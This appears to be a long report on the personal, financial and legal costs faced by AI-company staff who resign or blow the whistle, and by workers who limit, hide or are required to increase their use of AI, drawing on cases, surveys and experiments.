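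Suppose an engineer earns $300,000 a year in salary and $1.5 million a year in shares, and resigns with two years of shares still unvested. The engineer spends six months out of work, then joins either a rival on the same terms or a nonprofit that pays $150,000 a year and offers no shares.

| Over the two years | Salary | Shares | Total | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stays | $600,000 | $3,000,000 | $3,600,000 | – |
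| Joins a rival | $450,000 | $2,250,000 | $2,700,000 | $900,000 |
| Joins a nonprofit | $225,000 | $0 | $225,000 | $3,375,000 |

The sums are before tax and assume that share prices don't change. A typical engineer also gets less than the average, which a few very highly paid people pull up. But there would still be a gap between the last two rows if the numbers were smaller. Moving to a rival costs this engineer about a quarter as much as leaving the industry, so employees who resign lose most if they think no developer is acting safely.

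The legal risk is harder to estimate. Almost everyone at an AI developer signs a confidentiality agreement, and anyone who wants to warn the public must work out what they can say without breaking it. OpenAI dismissed the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner in April 2024 for allegedly leaking information. He said that he had shared a harmless planning document with outside researchers, and that the company's real objection was to a memo about poor security he had sent to the board. OpenAI denied that his concerns had led to his departure. An employee who would win such a dispute might still be unable to afford it.

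An employee who resigns also loses references, colleagues, and access to the company's unreleased models and computing power. For a safety researcher, losing that access may end a line of research. Foreign staff can also lose the right to stay in the country. A worker on an American H-1B visa generally has 60 days to find a new sponsor or leave.

An employee who protests may still be able to work for another developer. In California, almost all contracts that stop people from joining a competitor are unenforceable, but in Britain Google DeepMind has reportedly barred some staff from joining rivals for up to a year, on full pay. Although someone who calls the whole industry reckless has fewer potential employers, criticising one company needn't deter another from hiring the critic. Jan Leike, who helped lead OpenAI's work on controlling superintelligent AI, resigned in May 2024, complained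 publicly that safety had come second to "shiny products", and joined Anthropic within weeks.

Speaking out can also be stressful. Van der Velden and colleagues (2019) surveyed 27 Dutch whistleblowers for *Mental Health Problems Among Whistleblowers* and found that about 85 per cent had severe anxiety, depression, sleeping problems or similar symptoms, far more than in the general population. The sample is tiny, and the people who suffered most may be the most likely to join a support group and answer its surveys. Still, the study suggests that the harm can go well beyond money.

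### Timnit Gebru and Google

Timnit Gebru co-led Google's AI ethics team. In 2020 she and several others wrote a paper on the dangers of large language models, including their energy use and the biases they absorb from their training data. Google told her to withdraw the paper or remove the names of Google employees from it.

Gebru and Google agree that she replied with conditions. She wanted to know who had criticised the paper and what they had said, and wrote that she would work out a leaving date if Google refused. Jeff Dean, then head of Google's AI research, said this was an offer to resign, which the company accepted. He also said that the paper ignored relevant research and that she had submitted it too late for a proper review. Gebru says Google fired her. She had proposed to discuss a date after her holiday, but the company cut off her access immediately, citing an email in which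 she had criticised its treatment of women and minorities.

Google's account relies on a sentence she did write, but her account fits the events better, because an employer that merely accepts a resignation doesn't usually make it take effect the same day.

Thousands of Google employees and outside researchers signed a letter supporting Gebru. Pichai apologised for the distrust the episode caused, but not for the decision. In February 2021 the company promised to clarify its rules for reviewing research and to handle sensitive departures more carefully. It also dismissed the team's other leader, Margaret Mitchell, accusing her of moving confidential files out of the company. Mitchell had been searching her emails for evidence of how Google had treated Gebru.

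Gebru founded a research institute, DAIR, a year after she left, with $3.7 million from charitable foundations. Mitchell joined Hugging Face. The paper came out in March 2021 and became one of the best-known criticisms of language models, probably in part because Google had tried to keep its name off it.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticise the company or reveal that the agreement existed. If they refused, they could lose their vested shares, which most people would regard as pay they had already earned. Even if OpenAI let them keep the shares, it could exclude them from the occasional sales it organised, which were almost the only way to turn the shares into money.

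Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on AI governance at OpenAI, resigned in April 2024 because he had lost confidence that the company would act responsibly as its models became more powerful. He refused to sign a non-disparagement agreement when he left, which put his equity at risk. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) puts that equity at nearly $2 million. He has said it was about 85 per cent of his family's net worth.

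The news site Vox reported on the agreements in May. Within days Sam Altman said he was embarrassed, hadn't known about the clause, and that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested shares. The company dropped the clause and released most former staff from their promises not to criticise it. Kokotajlo kept his equity and later founded the AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, a widely read forecast of how AI might develop.

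OpenAI's claim that it had never used the power is some defence, but the threat could keep people quiet without being carried out. Nobody outside the company knows how many people signed, or what they would have said otherwise. Kokotajlo could not have known that OpenAI would back down, and he made his choice expecting to lose the money.

In June 2024 he and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". It asked AI companies to do four things:

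- stop using agreements that forbid criticism over risks;
- set up an anonymous way to report concerns to the board, regulators and an independent expert body;
- support a culture in which staff can criticise the company openly;
- not retaliate against people who go public after other channels have failed.

All the signatories who still worked at OpenAI signed anonymously. The signatories mainly argued that ordinary whistleblower law protects people who report lawbreaking, but many of the risks that worried them weren't yet illegal. OpenAI later published its policy on how staff can raise concerns, which met part of the request. The last item in the request is the most demanding for a company, which would have to tolerate criticism it considered wrong or unfair.

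### The departures of early 2026

In January 2026, OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive weeks after she objected to a product launch and raised concerns about children's safety. OpenAI said she had discriminated against a male employee and that her dismissal was unrelated to her objections. She denies the accusation. Sayidali and colleagues think it would be nearly impossible to prove retaliation in a case like this, and that coworkers who can't tell what happened may decide to keep quiet.

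The following month, researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic resigned publicly within a week of each other, as Barrett reported in *AI safety shake-up* (2026). Mrinank Sharma, who led a safeguards team at Anthropic, wrote to colleagues that "the world is in peril" from AI and other crises. He described how hard it was to let values govern actions, but didn't accuse Anthropic of breaking a particular rule. He planned to move back to Britain and study poetry.

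Zoë Hitzig left OpenAI over its decision to put adverts in ChatGPT. In a *New York Times* essay, she warned that people had told the chatbot their most private worries and that advertising would give the company a reason to exploit them. Her objection was much more specific than Sharma's, so OpenAI could have acted on it, but it went ahead with the adverts. Two weeks after Sharma left, Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause. Nothing suggests that his departure was connected to the decision.

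### Jacob Coxon

Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic on 8 September 2026 attracted far more attention. Coxon, who was 27, had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge quantities of data. He had moved because he thought Anthropic was more cautious, according to The Straits Times' *‘They’re playing with our lives’* (2026). He now decided to leave the industry.

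"Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote on X. He thought OpenAI's staff hadn't grasped how much was at stake. He thought Anthropic's staff had, but that they believed nobody else would act responsibly and so felt they had to be the first to build AI beyond human ability. He considered their efforts sincere. In his view, no company could responsibly build such AI without government intervention or a coordinated slowdown.

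Coxon had been at Anthropic for four months, and employees had to stay for six before any of their shares vested. He told Axios that he therefore had nothing to gain from "juicing up Anthropic's valuation", as Mills reported in *Scoop* (2026). This was a good answer to people who suspect that warnings about AI are advertising for it. He still owned shares in OpenAI, but he had criticised it just as harshly. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion, so staying two more months might have earned him a lot of money.

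His evidence was weaker than the size of his audience might suggest. He told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with competitors, but he worried that the race would lead it to do so, because a company under pressure has to "cut corners". His forecast is still worth hearing because it was based on inside knowledge.

Two senior colleagues who kept their jobs made the warning more convincing. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10 per cent. He also said that the company had no plan yet for keeping superintelligent AI under control, although he thought the risk from current models was low. Samuel Marks, another team leader, wrote that more senior employees were more concerned. Beatrice Nolan (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling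 with our lives'* that serving staff had mostly kept quiet during earlier resignations.

*I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026) reports that by 13 September Coxon's posts had 169 million views, 28 times as many as Leike's in 2024. Amodei said, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him", and then published a plan under which Anthropic would keep building.

Politicians responded quickly too. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to suspend AI development until the country had a federal regulator. One House Democrat told Axios that Congress should "act with urgency" (Solender, *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*, 2026). Coxon was due to testify to New York City Council on 5 October at the request of its speaker, Julie Menin (The Straits Times, *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing*, 2026). The council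 was considering several AI safety bills.

Coxon may have made it easier for four chief executives to support a slowdown in September and for Anthropic to pause some releases in November. But the summer's hacking incidents had already put the companies under pressure, and OpenAI had paused some training before he resigned. He also had to defend himself after resigning, denying that he had coordinated his exit with the industry's opponents.

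### What happens to whistleblowers in other industries

The people in these cases are not typical. Gebru, Leike and Kokotajlo were well known or soon became so, and fame makes it easier to raise money or find another job. Aschenbrenner went on to start an investment fund that manages more than a billion dollars. A less prominent engineer who leaves for the same reasons may spend a year looking for work without a reporter hearing about it. The cases also leave out people who considered objecting but decided they had too much to lose, and those people are the clearest evidence that the risks deter anyone.

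Research on other industries covers more ordinary people, but the results depend heavily on how researchers found those people. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010) examined 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees exposed 17 per cent of the cases that someone outside management brought to light. Of the employees who were named, 82 per cent said they were fired, quit under pressure or had their duties changed significantly as a result.

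Rothschild and Miethe (1999), in *Whistle-Blower Disclosures and Management Retaliation*, compared people across the United States who had reported wrongdoing with people who had seen it and said nothing. Around two-thirds of the whistleblowers said they had lost their jobs or had to retire, and almost as many said that employers in their field had blacklisted them. The two groups differed little in age, sex and similar characteristics.

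Surveys of whole workforces give much lower figures. In a 2010 survey by the US Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears federal employees' appeals, about a third of those who had reported wrongdoing and thought others knew they had done so said they had suffered reprisals or been threatened with them. *Whistleblowing in the Australian Public Sector* (Brown 2008) describes a survey of 7,663 public servants, in which 22 per cent of those who had reported wrongdoing felt that managers or colleagues had treated them badly.

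Much of the difference comes from the kinds of cases each study covers. A workforce survey includes minor reports, such as a clerk being thanked for reporting a colleague's false expenses, while a study of famous frauds covers people who threatened the whole company. Government staff are also harder to dismiss than most private employees. All four studies rely largely on whistleblowers' own accounts of their treatment, and some whistleblowers may have blamed retaliation for a dismissal that had another cause.

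Rothschild and Miethe found that retaliation was most certain and severe when the misconduct was part of how the organisation made its money. An AI researcher who says the company is building its main product too quickly is making that kind of complaint, so the higher figures may be the better guide. But AI researchers are scarce, so they can recover more easily from losing a job. No comparable study has followed a large group of people who objected inside AI companies.

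### What the law protects

Most private-sector employees in the United States can lose their jobs for criticising their employer in public. The main exceptions protect certain kinds of reports made to certain people. California's SB 53 created one that applies to frontier developers, several senators have proposed a broader federal one, and Anthropic has made its own written promise.

| | California's SB 53 | AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Anthropic's policy |
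|---|---|---|---|
| Status | In force since January 2026 | A bill in the Senate | A promise Anthropic can change |
| Who is covered | Employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents | Current and former employees and contractors | Job candidates and current and former employees |
| What they can raise | Dangers from catastrophic risk, and breaches of the act | Breaches of federal law, weak security, and "substantial and specific" dangers | Safety concerns about Anthropic |
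| Whom they can tell | The state attorney general, federal authorities, and people in the company who can act | Regulators, law enforcement, Congress, and people in the company who can act | The public |

SB 53 counts a risk as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage. Sayidali and colleagues think this threshold is too high, because an employee often can't tell in advance how bad an accident would be. An engineer who foresaw the Hugging Face hack might have had good reason to expect a serious break-in but not a billion dollars of damage. SB 53 may also fail to protect an employee who trains models but isn't responsible for assessing their risks, although California's general whistleblower law still covers employees who report a breach of the law.

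The act does help employees prove retaliation. Once an employee shows that a protected report contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. Large developers must also give staff an anonymous way to report dangers internally. But the right to report a danger doesn't oblige anyone to act on the report. The two OpenAI employees who warned executives about monitoring before the July hack needed someone to act on their warning more than they needed protection from dismissal.

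The U.S. Senate bill, the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), would go further by protecting someone who reports a failure to respond properly to a "substantial and specific danger", even if nobody has broken a law. The employee would need only a reasonable belief that the danger existed. Anyone who suffered retaliation could complain to the Labor Department, and could go to court if it hadn't decided within 180 days. An employee who won would get their job back, compensation and double back pay. An engineer on $300,000 who was out of work for a year would receive $600,000 in back pay, with interest. No contract or arbitration clause could take these rights away.

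Congress has often passed whistleblower laws one industry at a time, as it did for nuclear energy in 1978 and later for airlines, according to CITP's *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers*. Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, introduced the AI whistleblower bill in May 2025 with support from both parties. It was still in committee in July 2026, according to PolicySoup's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. AIP's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act of 2025* lists no action on the matching House bill since its introduction. In June 2026 Grassley and the Democrat Chris Coons proposed almost the same protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress nearly always passes. If the protections don't become law before this Congress ends in January 2027, supporters will have to reintroduce them.

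Neither SB 53 nor the federal bill would have done much for Coxon. He resigned, so he had no dismissal to challenge, and he reported no breach and spoke to the public on X rather than to a regulator. The federal bill wouldn't give Kokotajlo a right to criticise OpenAI publicly, but it would stop a company from using an exit agreement to prevent him from going to Congress. Neither measure offers a reward for reporting, which can make a large difference. Dyck and colleagues found that employees exposed 41 per cent of the frauds in health care, where people who report false claims on the government can receive a share of the money recovered, compared with 14 per cent elsewhere.

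Employees who criticise a company publicly may be relying on a promise that the company can withdraw. Anthropic says it won't impose a non-disparagement clause that could discourage current or former employees from publicly raising safety concerns. If an agreement does contain such a clause, the employee may say so, which rules out the secrecy that made OpenAI's agreements effective. Anthropic also promises to protect staff who report breaches of its safety policy internally, and lets them choose between several recipients in case the report concerns one of them.

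Anthropic had its own reason to put this promise in writing, because some of its past severance agreements had contained non-disparagement clauses. Sam McCandlish, one of its founders, acknowledged this in July 2024 and said the company would not enforce the clauses against people raising safety concerns. The current promise covers safety but not, for instance, criticism of a military contract or of how the company treats its staff, and it doesn't release anyone from confidentiality. Anthropic seems to have kept it so far. Coxon called the company irresponsible in front of millions of people, and there has been no report of legal action against him.

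### Would someone less careful take the job?

Many people who worry about AI work at frontier developers anyway, partly because they expect that if they left, the company would replace them with people who worry less and the models would become more dangerous. The philosopher Bernard Williams discussed a similar case in 1973. George, a chemist who opposes chemical weapons, is offered a job developing them and knows that if he refuses, a more enthusiastic chemist will take it.

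The strength of the argument against resigning depends on the job. Suppose a safety engineer finds ten serious flaws a year and the likely replacement would find seven. If the engineer resigns, three more flaws get through each year, as well as any that go unnoticed while the post is empty. But Coxon's job was to make models more capable. A replacement who worried less about extinction would do much the same work, and Anthropic would lose some time finding and training one. For a researcher in that position, the argument shows at most that leaving achieves little, not that it does harm.

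In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman pointed out that the people who care most about an organisation's failings are often the first to leave, which removes those who would have complained loudest. Resignations that are each reasonable could together leave an AI developer with nobody willing to object. But an employee who would never leave has little bargaining power.

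An employee whose warnings change decisions has a good reason to stay, but that reason is much weaker if the warnings go unanswered. Employees can easily misjudge how much influence they have, particularly with millions of dollars of unvested shares at stake. As a precaution, they can decide in advance what the company would have to do, or refuse to do, for them to leave, and tell a friend outside the industry. This works like a company's if-then commitment and has the same weakness, because whoever makes the commitment can revise it.

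Companies, like employees, argue that someone worse would take their place if they stopped, as Anthropic did when it withdrew its promise to pause. An engineer can therefore stay in a job for the same reason that the company continues its work. Each may be right about what would happen next, but nobody will stop if everyone reasons this way.

Williams himself replied that results aren't all that matters. George is responsible for what he does in a way that he isn't for what the other chemist does, and a theory that requires him to ignore this reduces his deepest convictions to one more item in a calculation. People who judge actions only by their results won't accept that, but they can still count a resignation's effects on everyone who hears about it. Coxon's departure may have delayed Anthropic's pretraining by very little, but it prompted Hubinger and Marks to tell the public what they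 believed, which they could have done at any time without anyone resigning.

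## What happens to workers who limit their own use of AI?

Most people who limit their use of AI at work have no part in building it. They may be translators, nurses or programmers who choose to do some or all of their job without it. A few have lost their jobs as a result. For most, the harm has been smaller and harder to measure. Colleagues who use AI openly can also be worse off for it.

### Why people hold back, and how

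Some people avoid AI because finding its mistakes takes longer than doing the work themselves. A nurse may not want to put patients' notes into another company's system. A junior programmer may want to learn to code unaided. An illustrator may object to models trained on artists' work without permission. Others don't want to help automate their colleagues' jobs or give money to companies they consider reckless.

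How workers limit their use of AI usually depends on why they do it. Someone who worries about accuracy can ask AI for ideas but look up the facts elsewhere, and someone who worries about losing a skill can write the first draft alone and then ask AI to criticise it. Someone concerned about confidentiality can keep certain documents out of the tool and still use it for other work. A person who objects for reasons of conscience may refuse to use AI at all, which is the hardest position to hold when the employer expects workers to use it.

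Workers who limit their use of AI seem to do so at least as often out of habit as out of principle. According to *AI at Work, Quantified*, a summary of polling by Gallup, people who use AI little or not at all often said they wanted to keep working as they do now. Other common reasons were ethics, privacy and a belief that AI wasn't useful.

Many American workers use AI rarely or not at all. In the second quarter of 2026, 52 per cent told Gallup they used it in their jobs at least a few times a year (Semafor, *More US employees are using AI, poll finds*, 2026). By August, 16 per cent used it every day and 32 per cent at least a few times a week, according to Gallup. Many of the rest may not be limiting their use by choice, since only 47 per cent of workers said in the earlier poll that their organisation had adopted AI tools.

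### What employers demand

An AI mandate is an employer's requirement that staff use AI tools. The best-known early example came from Shopify, which makes software for online shops. Its chief executive, Tobi Lütke, wrote to staff on 20 March 2025 that using AI well was now "a fundamental expectation of everyone at Shopify". Teams that wanted more people or resources would first have to show that AI couldn't do the work, according to BetaKit's *Shopify CEO Tobi Lütke tells employees to prove AI can’t do the job*. Lütke also added questions about AI to performance reviews. He wrote that anyone who wanted to opt out was "welcome to try", but that he didn't think it would work (quoted in Willison, 2025).

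Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, went further. Its chief executive, Brian Armstrong, bought every engineer licences for two AI coding assistants and gave them a week to start using the tools (Quiroz-Gutierrez 2025, *Coinbase CEO urged engineers to use AI*). He called those who hadn't done so to a Saturday meeting to explain themselves (Shibu 2025, *Coinbase’s CEO Fired Software Engineers Who Didn’t Adopt AI Tools*). Some had just come back from a trip. Armstrong said in an interview that others had no good reason, "and they got fired" (quoted in Fortune 2026).

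The engineers lost their jobs for failing to set up the tools, so the episode doesn't show how much they would have had to use them to stay. In May 2026 Coinbase cut about 14 per cent of its staff and said it would concentrate the rest around AI skills, according to Bloomberg Law's *Coinbase to Cut 14% of Staff, Citing Volatile Markets and AI* (2026). The company also blamed volatile markets, and nothing suggests that it laid people off because they avoided AI.

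In 2026 more employers built AI into ordinary performance management. Remote, which handles payroll and hiring for other companies, made five hours of AI training compulsory and warned staff that skipping it would count against them in their performance review (Royle 2026, *$3 billion Remote CEO told every employee to take a five-hour AI course*). The security company Mimecast grades its staff on AI but gives no credit for saving time alone (Stoller, December 2026, *Why one company won't reward workers for the time AI saves them*). Other employers require staff to spend a certain amount of time on AI platforms or use a set number of tokens (the fragments of text a model processes), according to a *Washington Post* article quoted in Slashdot's *Is Mandating AI Use in the Workplace Backfiring?* (2026).

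Some of these demands allow much more restraint than others. An employee at Remote can take the course and still decide which tasks to do without AI. A token quota measures only how much AI someone uses, so it penalises a person who uses it rarely but well.

Examples of AI mandates are much easier to find than figures on how common they are. Gallup tracks whether employers adopt AI and whether managers support it, but neither measure shows whether workers are required to use it. The best data on what employers do come from *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026), which surveyed 25,000 workers in Denmark in late 2024, across 11 occupations including teachers, accountants and software developers. About 40 per cent of workers had used a chatbot at work where employers did nothing to promote them, compared with 93 per cent where employers encouraged their use and also provided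 a chatbot and training. Only 28 per cent of that second group used one every day, so even with this encouragement most workers still did much of their work without AI.

### Does holding back harm a career?

Leaving AI skills off a CV can make it harder to get an interview. In *AI Skills Improve Job Prospects* (Stephany, Teutloff and Leone, 2026), 1,725 people with hiring experience, mostly in Britain and the United States, repeatedly chose between two invented candidates for jobs as an office assistant, graphic designer or software engineer. Listing AI skills raised a candidate's chance of an interview by 8 to 15 percentage points. The effect was weakest for graphic designers and stronger among recruiters who often used AI themselves.

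The recruiters were choosing between imaginary candidates, and an institute run by Microsoft, which sells AI tools, funded the study. Firpo and colleagues sent 1,185 applications to real British employers in 2021 and found that the value of AI skills depended heavily on the job. This was before ChatGPT existed, so employers may care more now. Stephany and colleagues also cite research showing that jobs requiring AI skills advertise about 20 per cent more pay than comparable jobs. But those employers may be paying for other abilities that tend to go with AI skills, so a worker who learned to use a chatbot would not necessarily earn 20 per cent more.

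None of this research tests restraint itself, because a person can learn the tools, list them on a CV and still do certain tasks without them.

Payroll records are more reassuring, though older. Humlum and Vestergaard linked their survey to official Danish data on pay and hours, and compared people who used chatbots with similar people who didn't, before and after ChatGPT came out. They found no effect on average earnings two years after its launch, and could rule out one larger than 2 per cent. This was true even of people who used chatbots daily and said they saved a lot of time.

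AI users were somewhat more likely to have changed occupation, and those who did saw their earnings grow 12 percentage points faster than other workers'. Too few people made such moves to affect the average, and ambitious people may be more likely both to try AI and to change jobs. But if such moves become more common, people who avoid AI could fall behind without taking a pay cut. The Danish records also end in December 2024, before the mandates at Shopify and Coinbase.

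Pay hardly moved, perhaps partly because workers kept the time they saved. Suh and Oh (2026), in *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time*, surveyed a representative sample of Korean workers and estimated that AI cut working time by 3.8 per cent, or about an hour and a half in a 40-hour week. People who saved more time didn't produce noticeably more. They mostly spent it on leisure at work, so a colleague who did without AI missed out on some free time but would not necessarily have looked less productive.

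### How much slower is work without AI?

In a well-known trial in early 2025, METR paid 16 experienced developers to work on software projects they knew well, and found that they took 19 per cent longer when they could use AI. That result supported programmers who avoid AI, but the tools it tested are now far out of date, and METR's next trial suggests that AI speeds developers up.

It began in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. As before, each developer listed tasks they planned to do, and METR decided at random which ones they could use AI for. METR (2026) gives these results:

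| | Change in time per task with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial, early 2025 | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| Second trial, returning developers | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| Second trial, new developers | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

Both of the newer ranges include no effect. METR thinks the true gain was probably larger, because the people who benefited most from AI were reluctant to give it up for an experiment. Between 30 and 50 per cent of the developers said they had kept some tasks out of the experiment because they didn't want to do them without AI. One compared working without it to crossing a city on foot after getting used to taking an Uber. METR called its data "only very weak evidence" on the size of the speedup.

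Workers' own estimates are much higher. In a later survey by METR (2026), respondents typically said that AI made them three times as fast and their work between 1.4 and 2 times as valuable. METR's staff, who know how badly people in the first trial misjudged AI's effect on their work, gave the lowest estimates of value of any group.

Workers who abstain from AI can look less productive than colleagues who use it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at one software company. In June 2025 the company's technology chief set a goal of doubling the number of pull requests, or proposed code changes, that each engineer completed per month. A developer's output rose by about 12 per cent on starting to use AI and, with practice, reached roughly 1.5 times its earlier level. If two engineers each completed 20 pull requests a month and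 only one adopted AI, that engineer would, with practice, complete about 30, and the other would look a third less productive.

Developers chose when to start, so the size of the effect is uncertain. The number of pull requests is also a poor measure of their usefulness. The company was unusually well suited to AI and didn't limit how much staff could use. But models have improved since the study ended in April 2026, so the gap in coding speed is probably wider now.

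Programmers at that company who abstained from AI were still affected by it. The number of pull requests each reviewer handled doubled, and human reviewers increasingly approved them without comment. The company didn't have to undo more changes than before, but *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on programming with AI, cites data on 22,000 developers in which bugs and review time grew several times faster than individual output. A programmer who writes code by hand may therefore spend more of the day checking code that a colleague's AI wrote, and a manager who counts only pull requests won't notice that work.

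### What using AI can do to skills

The best reason for holding back may be that people learn less when AI does the work. Bastani and colleagues tested this in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (2025), an experiment with nearly a thousand high-school students in Turkey. Students given an ordinary chatbot for maths practice scored 48 per cent higher during practice than students without one, but 17 per cent lower on a later exam taken without AI. A version that gave hints designed by teachers raised practice scores even more and largely avoided the harm to exam results.

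Adults who use AI at work also seem to risk learning less. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Shen and Tamkin, working with Anthropic, asked 52 programmers to complete tasks with a coding library they didn't know. Those who had an AI assistant weren't significantly faster, and they averaged 50 per cent on a quiz afterwards, compared with 67 per cent for those who worked without one. People who asked the assistant to explain things did much better on the quiz than people who let it write the code.

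Both tests came soon after the practice, so they show weaker learning, not the gradual loss of an existing skill. There is some evidence of such loss among doctors. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish clinics that had introduced AI to help find growths during colonoscopies. When doctors there worked without it, they found at least one precancerous growth in 22.4 per cent of patients, down from 28.4 per cent before the AI was introduced. The study wasn't a randomised trial, and a change in patients or workload could explain part of the fall.

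An employer could reasonably argue that some skills no longer matter if AI will always be there to do the work, just as long division matters less now that people have calculators. But people who check AI's work need to know enough to recognise its mistakes, and He and colleagues note that the ability to evaluate AI's code remains concentrated among experienced developers. Beginners therefore have more reason than experts to do some tasks without AI. They also have less standing to refuse a mandate to use it, and the benefit of refusing may not show until long after their next performance review.

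### The penalty for using AI

People who use AI can also face a social penalty for it. *Evidence of a social evaluation penalty for using AI* (Reif, Larrick and Soll, 2025) reports four experiments with 4,439 people. *People who use AI may pay a social price* (Dolan, 2025) describes each experiment.

In the first experiment, 497 people imagined doing a task with either AI or an ordinary software tool. Those who imagined using AI expected managers and colleagues to think them lazier and less competent, and were less willing to say how they had done the work. The next experiment showed that these fears were justified. In it, 1,215 people read short descriptions of employees who had received help from AI, help from another source or no help. Participants rated the AI users as lazier, less competent and less diligent than the others, whatever the employee's age, sex or occupation.

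In the third experiment, people playing the role of managers chose between candidates who used AI daily and candidates who never did, and were paid according to how well their chosen candidate performed. Managers who didn't use AI tended to prefer candidates who didn't either, while managers who used it frequently tended to prefer the daily users. In the last experiment, the penalty disappeared when the task clearly suited AI, such as sending personalised emails. The participants were all judging strangers online, and Reif told Dolan that the effect might be weaker between colleagues who know each other.

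Research inside companies suggests that the penalty for using AI depends on who is judging. In *Research: The Hidden Penalty of Using AI at Work*, Acar, Gai and colleagues (2025) had engineers at a large Chinese technology firm review identical code, and told some of them that its author had used AI. Those reviewers rated the author's competence 9 per cent lower, and the penalty was larger for women and older workers. Only 41 per cent of the firm's engineers had adopted the AI tool, and almost all of the penalty came from reviewers who hadn't.

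A study at Microsoft found no such bias. For *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases Code Review*, Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues (2026) asked 447 of the company's engineers in late 2025 to judge four pieces of code with randomly assigned labels. Saying that the author had used AI made no measurable difference to the ratings, but saying that the author was junior lowered them. Nearly 98 per cent of these engineers used AI to write code. Some may have overlooked the AI label, which was part of a short message beside the code, but the result fits the pattern in the Chinese firm.

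The penalty for using AI may fade as AI becomes normal, and a penalty for abstaining may replace it. In a study by Stephany and colleagues, recruiters who often used AI gave more credit for AI skills. For now, the same worker can face both penalties. An executive may mark them down for using too little AI, and a colleague who never uses it may mark them down for using any.

### Why workers hide what they do

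If AI improves the work but admitting to it damages a worker's reputation, the worker has an incentive to use it secretly. Suppose a report written with AI's help earns 10 more points from a manager, but the manager takes off 4 on learning that AI helped. Open use then gains the worker 6 points. Secret use gains 10, unless the manager discovers it and takes off 15 in total for the AI use and the deception. With a one-in-five chance of discovery, secret use gains 7 points on average (10 − 0.2 × 15), one more than open use. Open use is better only if the chance of discovery is above about 27 per cent.

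Workers who can't hide their use of AI may use it less, even if their work suffers. Almog (2025), in *Barriers to AI Adoption*, hired 450 American freelancers to sort images with the help of AI recommendations. An evaluator would help decide whom to invite back at double the pay. Some knew the evaluator would see only their accuracy, while others knew the evaluator would also see how often they changed an answer to match the AI's.

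The second group followed the AI's advice less, switching in 26.2 per cent of cases instead of 30.5 per cent, and their accuracy fell from 79.1 to 76.4 per cent. Almog had told them that the evaluator cared only about accuracy, but they still worried about how using AI would look. Their main fear was that relying on it would suggest a lack of confidence in their own judgement. When some of the freelancers later rated one another, they did penalise AI use. On average, they marked someone down slightly more for taking three extra AI recommendations than for getting one answer wrong.

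When an employer requires AI use, workers who would rather not use it have to look as though they do. In March 2025 a Chinese medical-device company ordered about 5,000 staff to send its AI assistant at least 200 queries a month. It warned those who missed the target and fined repeat offenders 200 yuan, about 2 per cent of average monthly pay. Gong, Hou and colleagues (2026) read the queries for *When Less Is More*.

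Of the employees who used the assistant, 12 per cent sent exactly 200 queries and 95 per cent sent no more than 220. Activity surged towards the end of each month. About 31 per cent of queries repeated an earlier one or had nothing to do with work. Roughly 45 per cent of staff ignored the mandate and still hadn't used the assistant by the end of May. Fewer than 15 per cent had tried it before the mandate, and about 40 per cent tried it for the first time in the two months after.

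That July the company halved the target. Its branches adopted the change at different times, which let Gong and colleagues compare them. The lower target cut queries by 30 per cent. Pointless queries made up about 90 per cent of the fall, and useful ones hardly changed. Monthly sales rose by 7 per cent among sales staff, the only group with individual results. The company still required employees to use AI, so this doesn't show that voluntary use would have been better. But some of the AI use these employees had wanted to avoid wasted the company's time as well as their own.

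Amazon had a similar difficulty with a leaderboard of token use, which Human Resources Director's *Amazon’s failed AI token leaderboard shows risk of volume over value* (2026) called a failure. Surveys also become less reliable when workers hide how much they use AI. Those who fear seeming lazy may understate their use to pollsters, and those under a mandate to use AI may exaggerate it.

### When the law protects a refusal

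American law gives workers no general right to do their jobs without AI. Most employers can dismiss someone who refuses a lawful task, and using a chatbot usually counts as one. The exceptions depend on the worker's reason for refusing.

Workers who refuse to use AI are often safest when they refuse on grounds of confidentiality. Most states protect employees who refuse to break the law. Federal privacy law restricts whom a hospital may share patients' records with, so a nurse could refuse to paste them into a public chatbot. That protection ends if the hospital buys a system that meets the legal requirements. Members of some professions can also cite their profession's rules on confidentiality and competence.

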